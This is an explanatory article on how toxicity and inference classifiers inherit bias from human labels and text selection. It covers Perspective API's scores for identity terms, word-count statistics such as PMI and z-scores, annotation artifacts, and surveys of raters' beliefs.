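# Bias that classifiers inherit from human labels: how it arises and how it is detected

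## How a classifier learns from human labels, and what label bias is

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories. It might sort comments into toxic and harmless, or job applicants into suitable and unsuitable. Developers build many classifiers from examples that people have already sorted. If those people sorted unfairly, or if somebody picked a lopsided set of examples, the classifier can repeat the unfairness on millions of new cases.

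Perspective API is a well-known example. Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, launched this free service in 2017 to score online comments for toxicity. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reported that Jigsaw's early toxicity classifiers gave unreasonably high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". That September, Fortune (2017) repeated a similar result from the technology site Engadget, a toxicity score of 87% for "I am a gay black woman". At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives its last day as December 31, 2026. The data will remain in use after that, because Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on the same Jigsaw datasets.

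### From labels to a score

Developers train such a classifier by supervised learning. They start with a collection of examples, in Jigsaw's case comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. Human annotators, or raters, label each comment "toxic" or "not toxic". The developers then use a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers to give each comment a score between 0 and 1. At first the scores don't match the labels. Training compares each score with the rater's label, adjusts the numbers slightly to shrink the gap, and repeats this over the whole collection until the scores follow the labels closely. The function can then score comments that no rater has read.

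What shrinks during training is the gap between the score and the label. Whether the comment was in fact toxic never enters the calculation.

The effect of a classifier's scores depends on how a site uses them. Sites often remove every comment that scores above a threshold, such as 0.8. If harmless comments containing the word "gay" score above the threshold, people on that site will find it hard to discuss anything that calls for the word. But Dixon and colleagues point out that the same skewed scores can have the opposite effect. If moderators read every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" may appear sooner than the rest.

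The false positive rate is the share of truly negative examples that a classifier marks positive. Suppose a site receives 1,000 harmless comments and the classifier flags 50 of them, a false positive rate of 5%. If 40 of the 1,000 comments contain the word "gay" and the classifier flags 20 of those, the rate for comments with that word is 50%. The overall rate doesn't show this difference.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so it needs no threshold. If two toxic comments score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the toxic comment scores higher in five of the six possible toxic-harmless pairs. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5. A classifier can have a good AUC and still be seriously skewed, as Dixon and colleagues showed with simulated scores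 for comments containing "tall", "average" or "short". The AUC was 0.93 within each set but 0.79 across all three, because harmless comments with "short" scored higher than many toxic comments from the other sets.

Text has to be turned into numbers before a classifier can learn from it. A word vector is a list of numbers that stands for a word, computed from large amounts of text so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. In a toy version with two numbers, "doctor" might be (0.8, 0.1), "nurse" (0.7, 0.2) and "gravel" (0.0, 0.9). Real vectors are longer. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) represents each tweet by 100 numbers. The vectors can be biased before anyone labels the text. *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models* (Shah, Schwartz and Hovy, 2019) treats this as a separate source of bias and gives the example of vectors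 that tie doctors more closely to male pronouns than to female ones.

Neural networks usually hold information in distributed representations, in which each concept is spread over many units and each unit helps represent many concepts. In a network with three units, for example, an insult might activate units 1 and 2, a mention of religion units 2 and 3, and a mention of sexuality units 1 and 3. No unit responds only to religion, so switching off unit 2 to make the network ignore religion would also damage its response to insults.

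### True labels, observed labels and label bias

The observed label is the one the annotator recorded, and the true label is the one a correct judgment of the quality of interest would give. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) borrow a model from survey research in which the observed label is the true label plus an error. They divide the error into parts due to the item (an ambiguous sentence), the annotator (habitual strictness, a lack of expertise) and temporary conditions (fatigue, a noisy room).

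Label bias consists of errors that fall systematically on one group or kind of text, whereas the random slips of a tired rater are noise. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) similarly treats label noise as generic disagreement between observed and intended labels, and label bias as systematic error associated with a group, an annotator, a tool or a protocol.

Li and colleagues give a formal version. Write Y* for the true label, Ỹ for the observed one and G for group membership. The labels are biased if, for some group g,

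P(Ỹ = Y* | G = g) ≠ P(Ỹ = Y* | G ≠ g).

In words, the labels are right more often for one group than for everyone else. Y* is not in the recorded data, so nobody can establish label bias from that data alone. The formula also misses differences in the direction of the errors. Suppose raters mislabel ten comments in a hundred for each of two groups, but for one group all ten are harmless comments marked toxic, and for the other all ten are toxic comments marked harmless. The two sides of the formula are equal, yet the raters have treated the groups very differently. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by giving each direction of error its own probability, which may differ by group.

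The most familiar source of such errors is biased human judgement. A rater may be prejudiced, or may not know how a community talks and so mistake a friendly remark for an insult.

The other main source of label bias is a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the quality of interest. Even accurately recorded labels can be unfair if they measure the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra help. The program predicted the cost of care rather than illness. Because Black patients had less access to care, less was spent on them than on equally sick white patients, so at any risk score they were considerably sicker than white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7%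 to 46.5%. Using arrests as a proxy for crime creates the same kind of problem.

Label bias can also come from a measuring instrument. Li and colleagues cite pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin and missed dangerously low levels about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. A label can also combine several sources of bias. For example, past promotions are a proxy for skill, and they also depend on managers' judgements.

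Toxicity labels can be an imperfect proxy for toxicity even when raters are not prejudiced. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the instructions for raters require only one of these two conditions. A rater who followed them perfectly would therefore label some comments toxic that do not meet the public definition.

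### Three sources of a word-label correlation

A word-label correlation exists when a word appears with a label more often than the label's overall frequency would predict. For example, 10% of all comments in a dataset might be labeled "toxic", compared with 60% of those containing a certain word. That 60% can arise in at least three ways, which the invented numbers below illustrate.

| Source | Comments with the word on the site | Truly toxic | Comments collected | Labelled toxic |
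|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real association | 100 | 60 | All 100 | 60 |
| Selection of texts | 300 | 60 | 100: all 60 toxic, 40 of the 240 harmless | 60 |
| Raters' judgement | 100 | 20 | All 100 | 60: all 20 toxic, 40 of the 80 harmless |

In the selection row, the odds that a comment with the word is toxic are 1 to 4 on the site and 3 to 2 in the collected sample, which is six times higher. This might happen if the collectors drew mostly on comments that users had reported. In the judgement row, the sample is representative but the raters flipped half of the harmless labels to toxic, so the observed toxic share is 20% plus half of 80%, or 60%. Both calculations follow the models of Favier and colleagues, in which selection bias multiplies a group's odds by a constant and label bias flips labels at a fixed rate. Real raters are unlikely to be so regular, and the paper presents its assumptions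 as simplifications.

A classifier that only counts words would be identical in all three cases. One that uses the whole sentence has more information, and in the judgement row its training data would include mild sentences labelled "toxic". But a word that really turns a mild sentence into abuse, as a slur can, would produce the same pattern. The training file contains texts and labels but no record of how either got there, so the model cannot learn to distinguish the sources. The people who built it sometimes can, if they know how they gathered the texts and can have the labels checked.

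Anyone correcting a biased classifier needs to know whether the bias comes from gaps in the data or from the labels, because the remedies differ. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces. She reduces the problem by adding photographs of women. A colleague has a program that predicts job candidates' suitability from human ratings, and it rarely rates women as suitable. He tries her solution and collects ratings of many more women, but the results don't change. The ratings were a biased proxy for actual qualification, so adding more of them repeated the bias. He needed different labels, either from better instructed raters or from a more direct measure of job performance.

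If the association is real, new texts or labels will not help, because there is no error to correct. The developer has to decide what the classifier should do. Women made up 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives in 2018, and Suresh and Guttag ask whether an image search for "CEO" should reproduce that figure. In toxicity detection, a word may be a fair guide to abuse on average but a bad reason to remove a particular harmless comment. A developer can try to make the classifier rely on context instead, or prevent it from using the word and accept some loss of accuracy.

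Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* reports that when the classifier flagged "I am a gay man" as toxic, the labels were not to blame. Jigsaw audited them and found them correct. Most of the training comments that mentioned race, religion or gender really were toxic, and the collection held too few harmless ones. On this account, the bias came partly from what people write and partly from the choice of texts. The explanation deserves some weight because Jigsaw had the data, and Dixon and colleagues reduced the problem by adding harmless sentences with the affected words. But people also judge the labels in an audit, and if they share the raters' blind spots, they will miss the raters' errors. Hartmann and colleagues are more cautious about the later Perspective models, which also flagged harmless dialect too often. They argue that without documentation of the annotators, their instructions and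 the texts, outsiders can measure such disparities but cannot explain them. Several causes may also act together, and Shah and colleagues note that selection bias and label bias often interact in ways that make them hard to separate.

### Whether toxicity has a true label

All of this assumes that a comment is either toxic or not. Some researchers start from this assumption. In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019), Jiang and Nachum assume an unknown but unbiased labelling function and a labeller who intends to be accurate but may be biased. The assumption is convenient because it defines the unbiased labels that a correction should try to recover.

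Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, doubt that there is always a single correct label. The task may be too vague to determine one, or reasonable people who understand the task perfectly may still disagree. Fleisig and colleagues also object to treating the majority's label as the truth. A rater far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but that rater may belong to the community under discussion and know more than the other raters. In that case, the average label may be the prejudiced one.

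Annotators can make errors even when a question has no single correct answer. Chew and colleagues extend their model so that each annotator can have their own correct answer, and the model still allows for errors. If one annotator always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does, both are right by their own standards. But an annotator who considers sarcasm offensive and fails to notice it in "Whatever you say, boss" has made a mistake by their own standard. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) likewise distinguishes questions with several valid answers from errors caused by misread guidelines or inattention.

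From here on, "true label" means the label an example would get from someone who correctly judged the quality of interest, using a stated definition and the context it requires. Context can change the true label. African American English (AAE), for example, is a rule-governed variety of English common among, but not unique to, African Americans. Some slurs have become ordinary words within AAE but remain offensive when outsiders use them, so the same tweet can deserve different labels depending on who wrote it. The true label may be unknown, and some comments may not have exactly one. "I am a gay man" is harmless on any sensible definition of toxicity, but "You're being ridiculous" may have no true label until someone specifies whose threshold counts. Anyone who claims that labels for comments like the second are biased has to state which standard they are using.

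## Counting words against labels in training data

The easiest way to look for a skewed word is to count how often it appears under each label in the training data. This doesn't require training a classifier or questioning raters.

### The word "gay" in Wikipedia comments

Dixon and colleagues counted words in the 127,820 Wikipedia comments used to train Jigsaw's early toxicity classifiers. They listed 51 identity terms, words that name a social group, and compared each term's frequency in toxic comments with its frequency in all comments. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but 0.5% of all comments. "Homosexual" and "queer" were almost as skewed, while "feminist" was equally common in both.

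To measure how this affected a classifier, they needed sentences with true labels that nobody would dispute. They wrote templates such as "I am a X person, ask me anything" (harmless) and "I hate all X" (toxic). Replacing X with the identity terms gave them 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. Because the terms share the same templates, any gap between the scores for two terms must come from the terms themselves.

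Dixon and colleagues corrected this by adding harmless text containing the most skewed terms until the toxic share for each term matched that of the whole collection. Going by the published percentages, about 640 comments contained "gay", and the word was six times as common in toxic comments as in the collection as a whole, so they needed about 3,200 more comments with the word, for a total of 3,840. They took the new text from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be harmless. When they had 1,000 of the additions labelled, 99.5% were judged harmless. They also balanced the additions by length, because toxic comments tend to be short and their neural network was sensitive to length.

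They added 4,620 texts in all. To test whether any clean texts would have helped, they also trained a control classifier with the same number of randomly chosen article texts. They trained each version ten times.

| Training data | AUC, ordinary comments | AUC, template sentences | Summed gaps in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 0.960 | 0.952 | 74.13 |
| Plus 4,620 random texts | 0.957 | 0.946 | 77.72 |
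| Plus 4,620 texts with skewed terms | 0.959 | 0.960 | 52.94 |

The targeted texts raised the AUC on the template sentences with almost no loss on ordinary comments. The random texts did not help. The last column sums the gaps between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate. For one classifier and 51 terms, that sum cannot exceed 51, so the figures presumably cover all ten training runs. If so, the average gap fell from about 15 percentage points to about 10. More than two thirds of the original unevenness remained.

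Dixon and colleagues added harmless text without changing any of the original labels. They argue that the original data had so few harmless mentions of the word that the network had little reason to learn the difference between an insult and a plain mention. The remedy's success doesn't prove them right, because the extra text would also have diluted any wrongly labelled comments. The audit in which Jigsaw found the labels correct is better evidence. Together, the two results suggest that the problem was largely which comments contained the word, not wrong labels.

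The sampling method may have added to the shortage. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) report in *Detection of Abusive Language* that the compilers of an extended version of this collection started with a random sample and added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. Harmless mentions of "gay" are probably rarer among such users than on the site as a whole.

### Pointwise mutual information and the z-statistic

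Researchers use two standard measures to compare words. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log( P(word, label) / (P(word) × P(label)) ).

Dividing top and bottom by P(word) gives an equivalent form that is easier to read, log( P(label | word) / P(label) ). A PMI of zero means the label is equally likely whether or not the word appears.

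For "gay", the calculation needs the share of all comments that were toxic. Dixon and colleagues give this share only for their test comments, which came from the same source, and there it was 9.6%. With that figure,

P(toxic | "gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 0.576.

Roughly 58% of the comments with "gay" were toxic, six times the 9.6% share among all comments. The PMI is the natural logarithm of 6, or 1.79. The ratio of 6 is 3% divided by 0.5%, so an error in the 9.6% would change the 58% but not the ratio or the PMI.

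PMI ignores the amount of evidence. A misspelling that occurs once, in a toxic comment, has a toxic share of 100% and a higher PMI than "gay". The z-statistic takes the number of occurrences into account:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n ).

Here p̂ is the toxic share of the n comments that contain the word, and p₀ is the share expected if the word made no difference. The denominator is the standard deviation of p̂ in that case, which is the typical size of a chance fluctuation. For "gay", n is about 639 (0.5% of 127,820) and the denominator is √(0.096 × 0.904 / 639), or about 0.0117. The observed share is 0.48 above the expected one, so z is about 41, while chance alone rarely produces a z above 3.

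The same arithmetic works for the other terms Dixon and colleagues list. Their percentages are rounded, so the results for rare words are rough.

| Word | Comments with the word | Toxic share among them | PMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 639 | 58% | 1.79 | 41 |
| homosexual | 256 | 38% | 1.39 | 16 |
| queer | 77 | 48% | 1.61 | 11 |
| muslim | 128 | 19% | 0.69 | 3.7 |
| black | 767 | 11% | 0.15 | 1.5 |
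| bisexual | 38 | 3% | −1.10 | −1.3 |

"Queer" has a higher PMI than "homosexual" but a lower z-score, because it occurs less than a third as often. "Black" is common, but the share of texts containing it that are labeled toxic is so close to the overall share that the difference could be due to chance.

The z-statistic counts every comment as separate evidence, which can be badly wrong. Wiegand and colleagues found that a single account had written 99% of the racist tweets in a widely used set of abusive tweets. The words that person used most would get very high z-scores, which would mostly reflect one person's vocabulary.

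### Annotation artifacts

Much of the work on word counts concerns natural language inference, a task with no obvious connection to prejudice. A classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open (the "neutral" label). The best-known collection of such pairs is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). To create it, crowd workers read a photo caption, which served as the premise, and wrote three hypotheses for it, one for each label.

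Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right 67% of the time, against 34% for always guessing the most common label, even though the task should be impossible without the premise. The workers who wrote the hypotheses had left clues to the labels, which the paper calls annotation artifacts. To contradict a caption, they often wrote "nobody" or "no", or claimed that the people in it were sleeping. To write an entailed sentence, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". In neutral sentences, they tended to invent details, using words like "tall", "sad" or "favorite".

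Some of these habits probably came from the instructions, which gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of an entailed sentence for a caption about two dogs running through a field. Both "animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most typical of entailment by PMI. Because PMI tends to overrate rare words, Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every raw count, so that a word seen once under one label and never under the others counted as 101 against 100 and 100.

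The people who made the data caused these artifacts through the sentences they chose to write, not by mislabeling examples. The hypothesis that nobody is outdoors does contradict a caption about people in a park. Gururangan and colleagues write that artifacts "do not render any particular example incorrect".

Language models that write such sentences leave even stronger clues. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4 and two open models almost the same instructions as the SNLI workers. Classifiers given only the resulting hypotheses reached 86% to 96% accuracy, compared with 72% on the human sentences. GPT-4 often contradicted captions with people "swimming in a pool", a phrase that occurs more than 10,000 times in the GPT-4 data. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a hypothesis-only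 model trained on the human-written SNLI sentences still relied on "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" to recognise contradictions.

### Why more data from the same process does not help

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple mathematical model of how such correlations get into a dataset. Suppose that in fair data a word appears equally often with two labels, y = 1 and y = 0. Someone building a dataset draws an example at random. If it contains the word and has y = 0, they reject it with probability r, which is the strength of the bias, and draw again. They keep all other examples.

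Out of 200 draws that contain the word, 100 have y = 1, and all of these survive. Of the 100 with y = 0, only 100(1 − r) do. The share of y = 1 among the survivors is therefore

p(y = 1 | word) = 100 / (100 + 100(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

This is 1/2 with no bias and 2/3 when r = 0.5, and it approaches 1 as r approaches 1. It does not depend on the size of the collection, so collecting more data in the same way makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce the bias.

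The variance shows how much more precise. Write p for 1/(2 − r). Each example with the word counts as 1 with probability p and as 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging n independent examples divides this by n:

variance of p̂ = p(1 − p)/n = (1 − r) / ((2 − r)² n).

The variance formula in *Competency Problems* squares the fraction (1 − r)/(2 − r)² before dividing by n, apparently by mistake. For r = 0 it gives 1/(16n), but the variance for a fair coin is 1/(4n). The error doesn't affect the argument, which only requires the variance to shrink as n grows, and the z-test in the same paper uses the correct value.

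Larger collections therefore show more detectable artifacts. With a mild bias of r = 0.1, p is about 0.526. A word that occurs 100 times would then have an expected z of about 0.5, which is too small to notice. At 10,000 occurrences, the expected z is above 5.

Gardner and colleagues offer the model as a first approximation to the outcome of many kinds of bias, and don't claim that people literally reject examples in this way. It is also useful for judging when a change of process might work. Hiring more annotators should make their habits cancel out if those habits differ, but it won't if they all read the same example about dogs in a field.

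### Small skews in common words

Gardner and colleagues then computed z for every word in SNLI, with p₀ = 1/3 because the three labels are equally common. With 28,000 words, many would pass an ordinary threshold by chance, so they used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted risk of a false alarm (here 1%) by the number of tests. This raises the threshold to a z of about 5. A word that occurs 100 times reaches it if about 57% of those occurrences are in examples with the same label, while a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 36%.

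Very many words qualified, many more than PMI would have picked out. "Nobody" was an obvious one. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) counted 2,368 training examples that contained the word and were labelled "contradiction", and 13 that contained it and had any other label, which gives a z of about 68. But the words with the highest z for the neutral label were "for" and "to", and for entailment it was "there". The labels of examples containing these words are only slightly uneven, so a list sorted by PMI would rank the words low.

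Fang, Do and colleagues (2023) later used the test in *CKBP v2* on a collection of common-sense statements whose labels were not equally common. They set p₀ to each label's overall share, as in the calculation for "gay" above, and ignored words that occurred fewer than 20 times. The test flagged 83 of 3,852 words.

To test whether models pick up the small skews, Gardner and colleagues took a model trained on SNLI and gave it single words as input, with the other sentence left empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z with the 50 with the lowest. On average, the model's probability for the label was higher for the high-z words than for the low-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, a similar collection about a hundredth the size, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues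 acknowledge that a lone word is a very unnatural input and that the model may treat the same word differently inside a sentence.

Serrano and colleagues avoided that problem by testing models on ordinary sentences. They took test examples containing strongly skewed words and checked whether models did better when the example had the word's usual label. On SNLI, the models clearly did. The researchers then reweighted the training examples so that thousands of words became less skewed, and trained new models. The bias weakened but remained strong. One reason may be that balancing single words had made pairs of words more skewed.

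### Is every word-label correlation spurious?

Gardner and colleagues base their test on the strong assumption that, in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. They call such tasks competency problems. Their example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. It can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader reads the whole sentence before deciding what the reviewer thought.

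Gardner and colleagues argue that "amazing" is a distraction if the aim is to find out whether a machine understands how people express opinions, because a machine can use the word without understanding anything. The natural objection is that the word is a good clue, since people mostly use it to praise things and the correlation can arise without biased annotators. Gardner and colleagues accept that it is useful to someone who only wants to sort reviews accurately. They also concede in a footnote that some correlations in their own data on sentence structure are not artifacts, since grammar nearly forces the answer.

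Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows how strict the premise is. In a small artificial grammar of restaurant reviews, "delicious" is uninformative only if writers of bad reviews say "wasn't delicious" exactly as often as writers of good reviews say "was delicious", which almost never happens in real writing. Even if the counts balanced, the word would still matter, because changing "delicious" to "disappointing" would reverse the meaning of a sentence. Eisenstein prefers a causal question: would the correct label change if only this word changed? Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" doesn't change the sentiment, so a correlation between "pizza" and praise is the kind to worry about.

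Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) add a practical difficulty in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*. Suppose a training set has four examples, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each word appears equally often with both labels, yet a model can memorise the four pairs and then fail on "not very good". Balancing the pairs as well would remove the only information from which a model could learn what "not" does.

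The premise is therefore too strong as a definition of bias. It treats "amazing" and "gay" alike, though a moderator has good reason to treat them differently. The z-test is still useful for listing words to check, but someone who knows the task has to check them. Eisenstein's question helps with that, though it doesn't always have a clear answer. "I am a gay man" and "I am a tall man" are equally harmless, so the word should not matter there. But "I hate gay weddings" is a different sort of remark from "I hate long weddings". In some sentences the word does affect toxicity, and a classifier forbidden to use it would miss them.

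### Who caused a correlation, and whether a model uses it

The counts for "gay" are compatible with all three sources of a word-label correlation. If only 9.6% of Wikipedia comments with the word were truly toxic, the same rate as for comments overall, the share labeled toxic could still have reached 58% because collectors missed 92% of the harmless ones or because raters marked 53% of the harmless ones as toxic. The share could also be 58% because the word really does appear mostly in abuse. The PMI would be 1.79 and z about 41 in all three cases.

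In the set of abusive tweets that Wiegand and colleagues examined, "commentator" and "football" were among the words most strongly tied to abuse. They could trace this to how the tweets were collected because the set's creators had documented their searches. The searches had brought in many tweets about whether women should be football commentators, a subject that attracts sexist remarks. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on this data and ran it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, when at most 5% were. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) also traces links between keywords and abuse labels to the way researchers sampled posts. To find the source of the correlation between African American English and toxicity labels, researchers had to experiment on the raters.

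Counts are also an unreliable guide to what a model has learned. Serrano and colleagues compared two models on QNLI, another collection of sentence pairs, so the word counts were the same for both. They found strong bias in a small network trained from scratch, but only weak and inconsistent signs of it in a large model that had already been trained on other text.

"Bisexual" may be an opposite case. In the data of Dixon and colleagues, it was rarer in toxic comments than in comments overall, so a search for suspicious words would have missed it. Yet it seems to have had the original classifier's second-highest false positive rate, after "queer", judging by the apparent order of terms in their chart. Only about 38 training comments contained the word. The classifier may have had too few examples to learn that it was harmless, or it may have treated it like "gay" and "homosexual", which people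 use in similar sentences.

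## Studies of the people who write the labels

Word counts can show that a word appears disproportionately often in posts labelled "toxic", but not whether the raters judged those posts unfairly. Researchers can investigate this by asking many people to rate the same posts, asking about their beliefs, and comparing the ratings with the beliefs.

### Racist beliefs and toxicity ratings

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies of American crowd workers. In the first, 641 people rated 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were anti-Black, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". Five were in African American English, with no swearwords or racist content, and five contained swearwords. The participants then answered questions about seven attitudes. To measure racist beliefs, the researchers asked how much they agreed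 with statements such as "Racial minorities are getting too demanding in their push for equal rights".

The table gives the main correlations, which can run from −1 to 1.

| Rater's attitude | Anti-Black posts rated offensive | Anti-Black posts rated racist | AAE posts rated racist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 | 0.09 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 | not significant |
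| Support for free offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 | not significant |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) |

Racist beliefs and the racism ratings of anti-Black posts share about a third of their variation, as measured by the squared correlation. For the AAE posts, the share is less than 1%. No attitude correlated significantly with how offensive people found the AAE posts. White raters did not find these posts significantly more offensive than Black raters did, although Sap and colleagues had expected them to.

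The second study was closer to an ordinary labelling job. It had 173 raters and 571 posts, and two Black people, two white liberals and two white conservatives rated each post. Raters who scored higher for racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings. Conservatives rated the AAE posts as both more offensive and more racist. Racist beliefs had only a borderline association with how offensive raters found these posts and none with how racist they found them, the reverse of the first study. This time the AAE posts could contain swearwords. Conservatives had found swearing more offensive in the first study, so they may have been reacting partly to it.

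There is therefore strong evidence that people with racist beliefs are more lenient towards anti-Black posts, but only weak evidence that they are harsher towards AAE. All of this evidence is correlational. Racist beliefs had a correlation of 0.70 with conservative politics, so their effects are hard to separate. Participants also gave their opinions after rating the posts, so the posts may have influenced those opinions. The experiment in which researchers told some raters a tweet's dialect is better suited to showing a cause, because the researchers controlled what the raters knew.

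A correlation between raters' beliefs and their ratings also doesn't show which ratings are right. Someone could use the same table to argue that people who worry about hate speech are oversensitive, since they gave anti-Black posts higher ratings. Answering that argument requires reading the posts. The remark about Black doctors is racist on any sensible definition, so the lenient raters were wrong about it. For a more ambiguous post, the survey would produce the same kind of correlation but no way to decide which raters were right.

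Sap and colleagues also compared the ratings with Perspective API's scores for the same posts. For anti-Black posts, the API's scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people who scored low (0.17). The difference was just short of statistical significance, and they call this part of their work a pilot.

### Stereotypes, disagreement and classifier errors

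Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, looked for stereotypes at each stage, from the individual rater to the trained classifier. They asked 857 American adults to rate the warmth and competence of a typical member of each of eight groups, including Muslims, immigrants and liberals. The same people then judged whether 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each group, were hate speech. Earlier annotators had disagreed about all of these posts.

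For each extra point of competence that participants attributed to a group on an eight-point scale, they labelled 3% more of the posts about that group as hate speech, and their odds of disagreeing with other participants were about 25% lower. Perceived warmth had no significant association with either. The disagreement result needs some caution because the paper's formula counts the people a participant agreed with. This is presumably a slip, but taken literally it would reverse the finding.

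Davani and colleagues next examined the full set of 27,665 Gab posts, which 18 trained research assistants had labelled. The assistants often disagreed, and the 2021 preprint, *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, gives their agreement as 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers had no questionnaire about the assistants' beliefs, so they measured stereotypes with word vectors. They counted a group as competent if the vector for its name was close to the vectors for words with meanings such as "able".

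Like the survey participants, the assistants disagreed more about posts that mentioned groups with a low competence score. But the assistants labelled such posts as hate speech more often, whereas the survey participants had done so less often. This may be because the assistants' training emphasised attacks on marginalised groups. Gab users may also attack these groups more, in which case the labels could be right.

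Three classifiers trained on the assistants' majority labels made more false positives for groups stereotyped as cold or incompetent. The classifiers showed no consistent pattern in the hate speech they missed. The size of the effect on false positives is unclear. For one classifier, the paper reports a 20% drop in false positives for each one-point rise in competence score, but no group name scored above 0.22.

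The classifiers may have learned the raters' stereotypes, but there are other possible explanations. Two of the classifiers had already learned from large amounts of other text, which contains the same stereotypes. This earlier training cannot be the whole explanation, because the third classifier used only weighted word counts from the Gab posts and showed a similar pattern. The pattern could also reflect a real association, if Gab users do attack some groups more than others. And because Davani and colleagues measured errors against the majority label, any mistake shared by most of the assistants would have counted as correct.

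### Members and non-members of the targeted group

Another approach is to ask the people a post is about. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected 40,000 labels from 828 Americans for 6,822 posts about eight groups. Six people rated each post, three of them members of the group it was about. A language model had written the original posts, and in 4,302 cases the raters saw a post with an invented earlier comment and reply.

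Members and non-members disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Usually, non-members saw harm where members did not, especially in posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people. For posts about Asians, non-members more often missed harm that members saw. Two panels of three people from the same group would also disagree sometimes, so membership cannot explain the whole 27.5%. The direction of the disagreements is better evidence that membership matters, because chance alone should not favour one side.

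There is good reason to trust members' labels in this study, because the question was whether a post would be toxic to their group. Suvarna and colleagues go further and propose members' labels as the standard for toxicity detection. They trained the same language model on three versions of the labels and tested it on 669 other posts. Its accuracy was 75.2% with members' labels, 74.9% with the majority label of all raters and 72.3% with non-members' labels. The model trained on members' labels got two more posts right than the one trained on majority labels. The test also treated members' labels as correct, which favours a model trained on them.

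Members of a group don't all agree either. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) describes varied attitudes to reclaimed slurs within communities, and Suvarna and colleagues warn that a group's average hides the range of its members' views. Replacing one majority's labels with another's can therefore hide the views of a different minority.

### How majority voting erases a minority view

Most datasets keep only the label that the majority of raters chose. Suppose five raters, A to E, label six posts. D and E speak African American English and know the coded insults used against their community, while A, B and C do neither.

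| Post | A | B | C | D | E | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open threat | toxic | toxic | toxic | toxic | toxic | toxic |
| Recipe | harmless | harmless | harmless | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| Friendly AAE greeting | toxic | toxic | toxic | harmless | harmless | toxic |
| Friendly AAE joke | toxic | toxic | toxic | harmless | harmless | toxic |
| First coded insult | harmless | harmless | harmless | toxic | toxic | harmless |
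| Second coded insult | harmless | harmless | harmless | toxic | toxic | harmless |

D and E agree on every post, but the other raters outvote them on four of the six. The majority labels are identical to A's, so the dataset would be the same without D and E. Hiring 100 raters in the same proportions would produce the same labels.

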